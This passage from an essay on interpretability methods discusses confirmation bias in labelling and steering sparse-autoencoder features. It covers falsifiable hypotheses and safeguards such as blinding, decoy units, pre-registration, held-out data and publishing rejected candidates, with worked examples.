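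The disclosure matters even more for another result. The researchers tested whether features that fire often steer better. They had added some features by hand because these fired often and seemed likely to steer well. Including them could have produced a correlation even if there was none among the rest, so the researchers left them out "to avoid further bias". Among the remaining 50 features, the rank correlation between frequency and intended changes was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

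If the early results came from some of the same 50 features, the correlation partly repeats the observation that suggested it. Another limitation, which the researchers point out, is that all 50 features have very good descriptions. Readers can raise these objections only because the researchers report which features they added and why.

### The case for falsifiable claims

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition. It warned that people looking through visualisations can pick examples that exaggerate a pattern, whether or not they mean to. It compared this to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. Each unrecorded choice of model, example or threshold gives the researcher another chance to reach the expected result.

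A falsifiable hypothesis states a result that would show it to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to a concept:

1. "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test.
2. "If selectivity matters, the network should contain selective neurons" is testable, but finding some would show little. They might exist by chance or have no effect on the output.
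3. "Ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy" predicts the result of an intervention.
4. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which inputs. Ablating a neuron for curves should do most harm on images of round objects, and more selective neurons should do more harm. It also names a rival explanation, that the network represents curves in a direction across many neurons. In that case, removing the direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

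Many claims about labelled units resemble the second version, because they report that a unit for some concept exists. Practice has since improved. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers who use interventions more often state hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But it adds that a proper test needs a stable unit, predictable effects and a clear standard for success. SAE features that disappear when researchers retrain the SAE do not meet the stability requirement.

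The usual reply is that exploratory research needs free choice, because nobody knows in advance which concepts a model represents and a strict plan can prevent useful discoveries. For example, hardly anyone would have planned a search for the hockey neuron that turned out to respond to Canada. Leavitt and Morcos agree that intuition is an essential first step, but they object to stopping there.

Researchers can explore freely and still test strictly if they confirm their findings on data they did not use to form the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher tries steering with 200 units, none of which has a real effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. About ten will look successful. If the researcher tests those ten on new prompts, the expected number of false successes falls to 0.5. New data helps less when it has the same flaw as the old data. For the hockey neuron, a second set of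 athletes' names would have had this problem.

### Safeguards and what gets past them

No single precaution deals with every form of confirmation bias. Most are cheap compared with training an SAE, but each leaves some errors undetected.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Judging a unit by the result one hopes for | The examples mislead every reader |
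| Decoy units | Accepting anything with a plausible pattern | Real false positives are more convincing than the decoys |
| Second reader | One person's unusual or careless judgements | Both readers make the same mistake |
| Criteria set in advance | Changing the standard to fit a unit, or stopping early | The standard itself is poor |
| Held-out data | Labels that fit only the examples behind them | Both sets of data have the same flaw |
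| Publishing rejected candidates | Presenting the best cases as typical | Nobody checks the rejected ones |

A blinded reader doesn't know which concept the detector was looking for, how highly it ranked a unit or whether the unit steered well. Researchers have used blinded ratings to compare SAE features with neurons, but those ratings don't show how much blinding changed the results. Kim and colleagues made a limited test of this in four comparisons on ImageNet. Showing participants the true class names lowered accuracy by 2 to 3.6 percentage points in three comparisons and raised it by 1.2 points in the other. With 50 people per study, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

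Blinding can also remove information a reader needs. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rejected the faulty model only if they knew about possible cues. It is better for the reader to describe each unit before learning the intended concept, then judge whether it matches. This keeps the hypothesis from influencing the description, while still letting the reader use their knowledge of the problem when judging the match.

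**Decoy units.** Decoys are units that the researcher knows to be wrong and mixes in with the real candidates. They measure how often a reader accepts a wrong unit, a rate that the case studies could not supply. Suppose a reader accepts 12 of 20 decoys and 18 of 20 units that earlier tests have firmly established. The estimated acceptance rates are 60% for wrong units and 90% for right ones. If the same reader accepts 70 of 100 real candidates, the share of right units among the candidates, p, satisfies

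0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.7

This gives p = 1/3, so only about 30 of the 70 accepted units would be right. The estimate is rough with 20 units of each kind, and it will be too optimistic if the decoys are easier to reject than the detector's own mistakes, so the decoys should come from searches for closely related concepts.

There is some evidence that similar controls change conclusions. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied how people's existing beliefs affect their evaluations of explanations of language models. Adding models of varying quality and examples designed to mislead the models changed which explanation methods performed best. Without these controls, the researchers could have recommended the wrong method.

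Kaur and colleagues had two of the paper's authors independently code the survey answers for signs of suspicion. The two agreed perfectly (Cohen's κ = 1) on the 12% of the data that both coded, so careless coding is unlikely to explain the results. But their agreement would not reveal a mistake that both made because they expected the same result, so at least one coder should come from outside the project.

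A curator can decide beforehand how many units to read, what counts as a match and which result would lead them to reject a label. This makes it harder to stop at the first unit that looks convincing. The tests that searched for counterexamples to reasoning features used thresholds set in advance.

Kaur and colleagues registered eight outcomes and five comparisons for each before analysing their survey, making 40 planned tests. If none of the differences were real, about two tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this. They also replaced one of the statistical tests and explained why, a change readers can see because the original plan was registered.

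Bouzid and colleagues had GPT-4o write each feature description from 50 examples, then scored it on up to 200 examples from different patients. A description that fitted only a few patients' reports would have scored badly. But all the reports came from the same collection, so patterns common to that collection could have influenced both the descriptions and the scores.

**Publishing rejected candidates.** Bouzid and colleagues scored descriptions for 99.5% of their SAE's features and released the descriptions with the SAE. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5. They note that most earlier studies report on only a subset of features, so it is hard to know how common interpretable features are. A paper that showed only the 288 could have made the same SAE look much more interpretable. Publishing the full list also lets other researchers try steering with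 the features the team rejected and find out whether any work.
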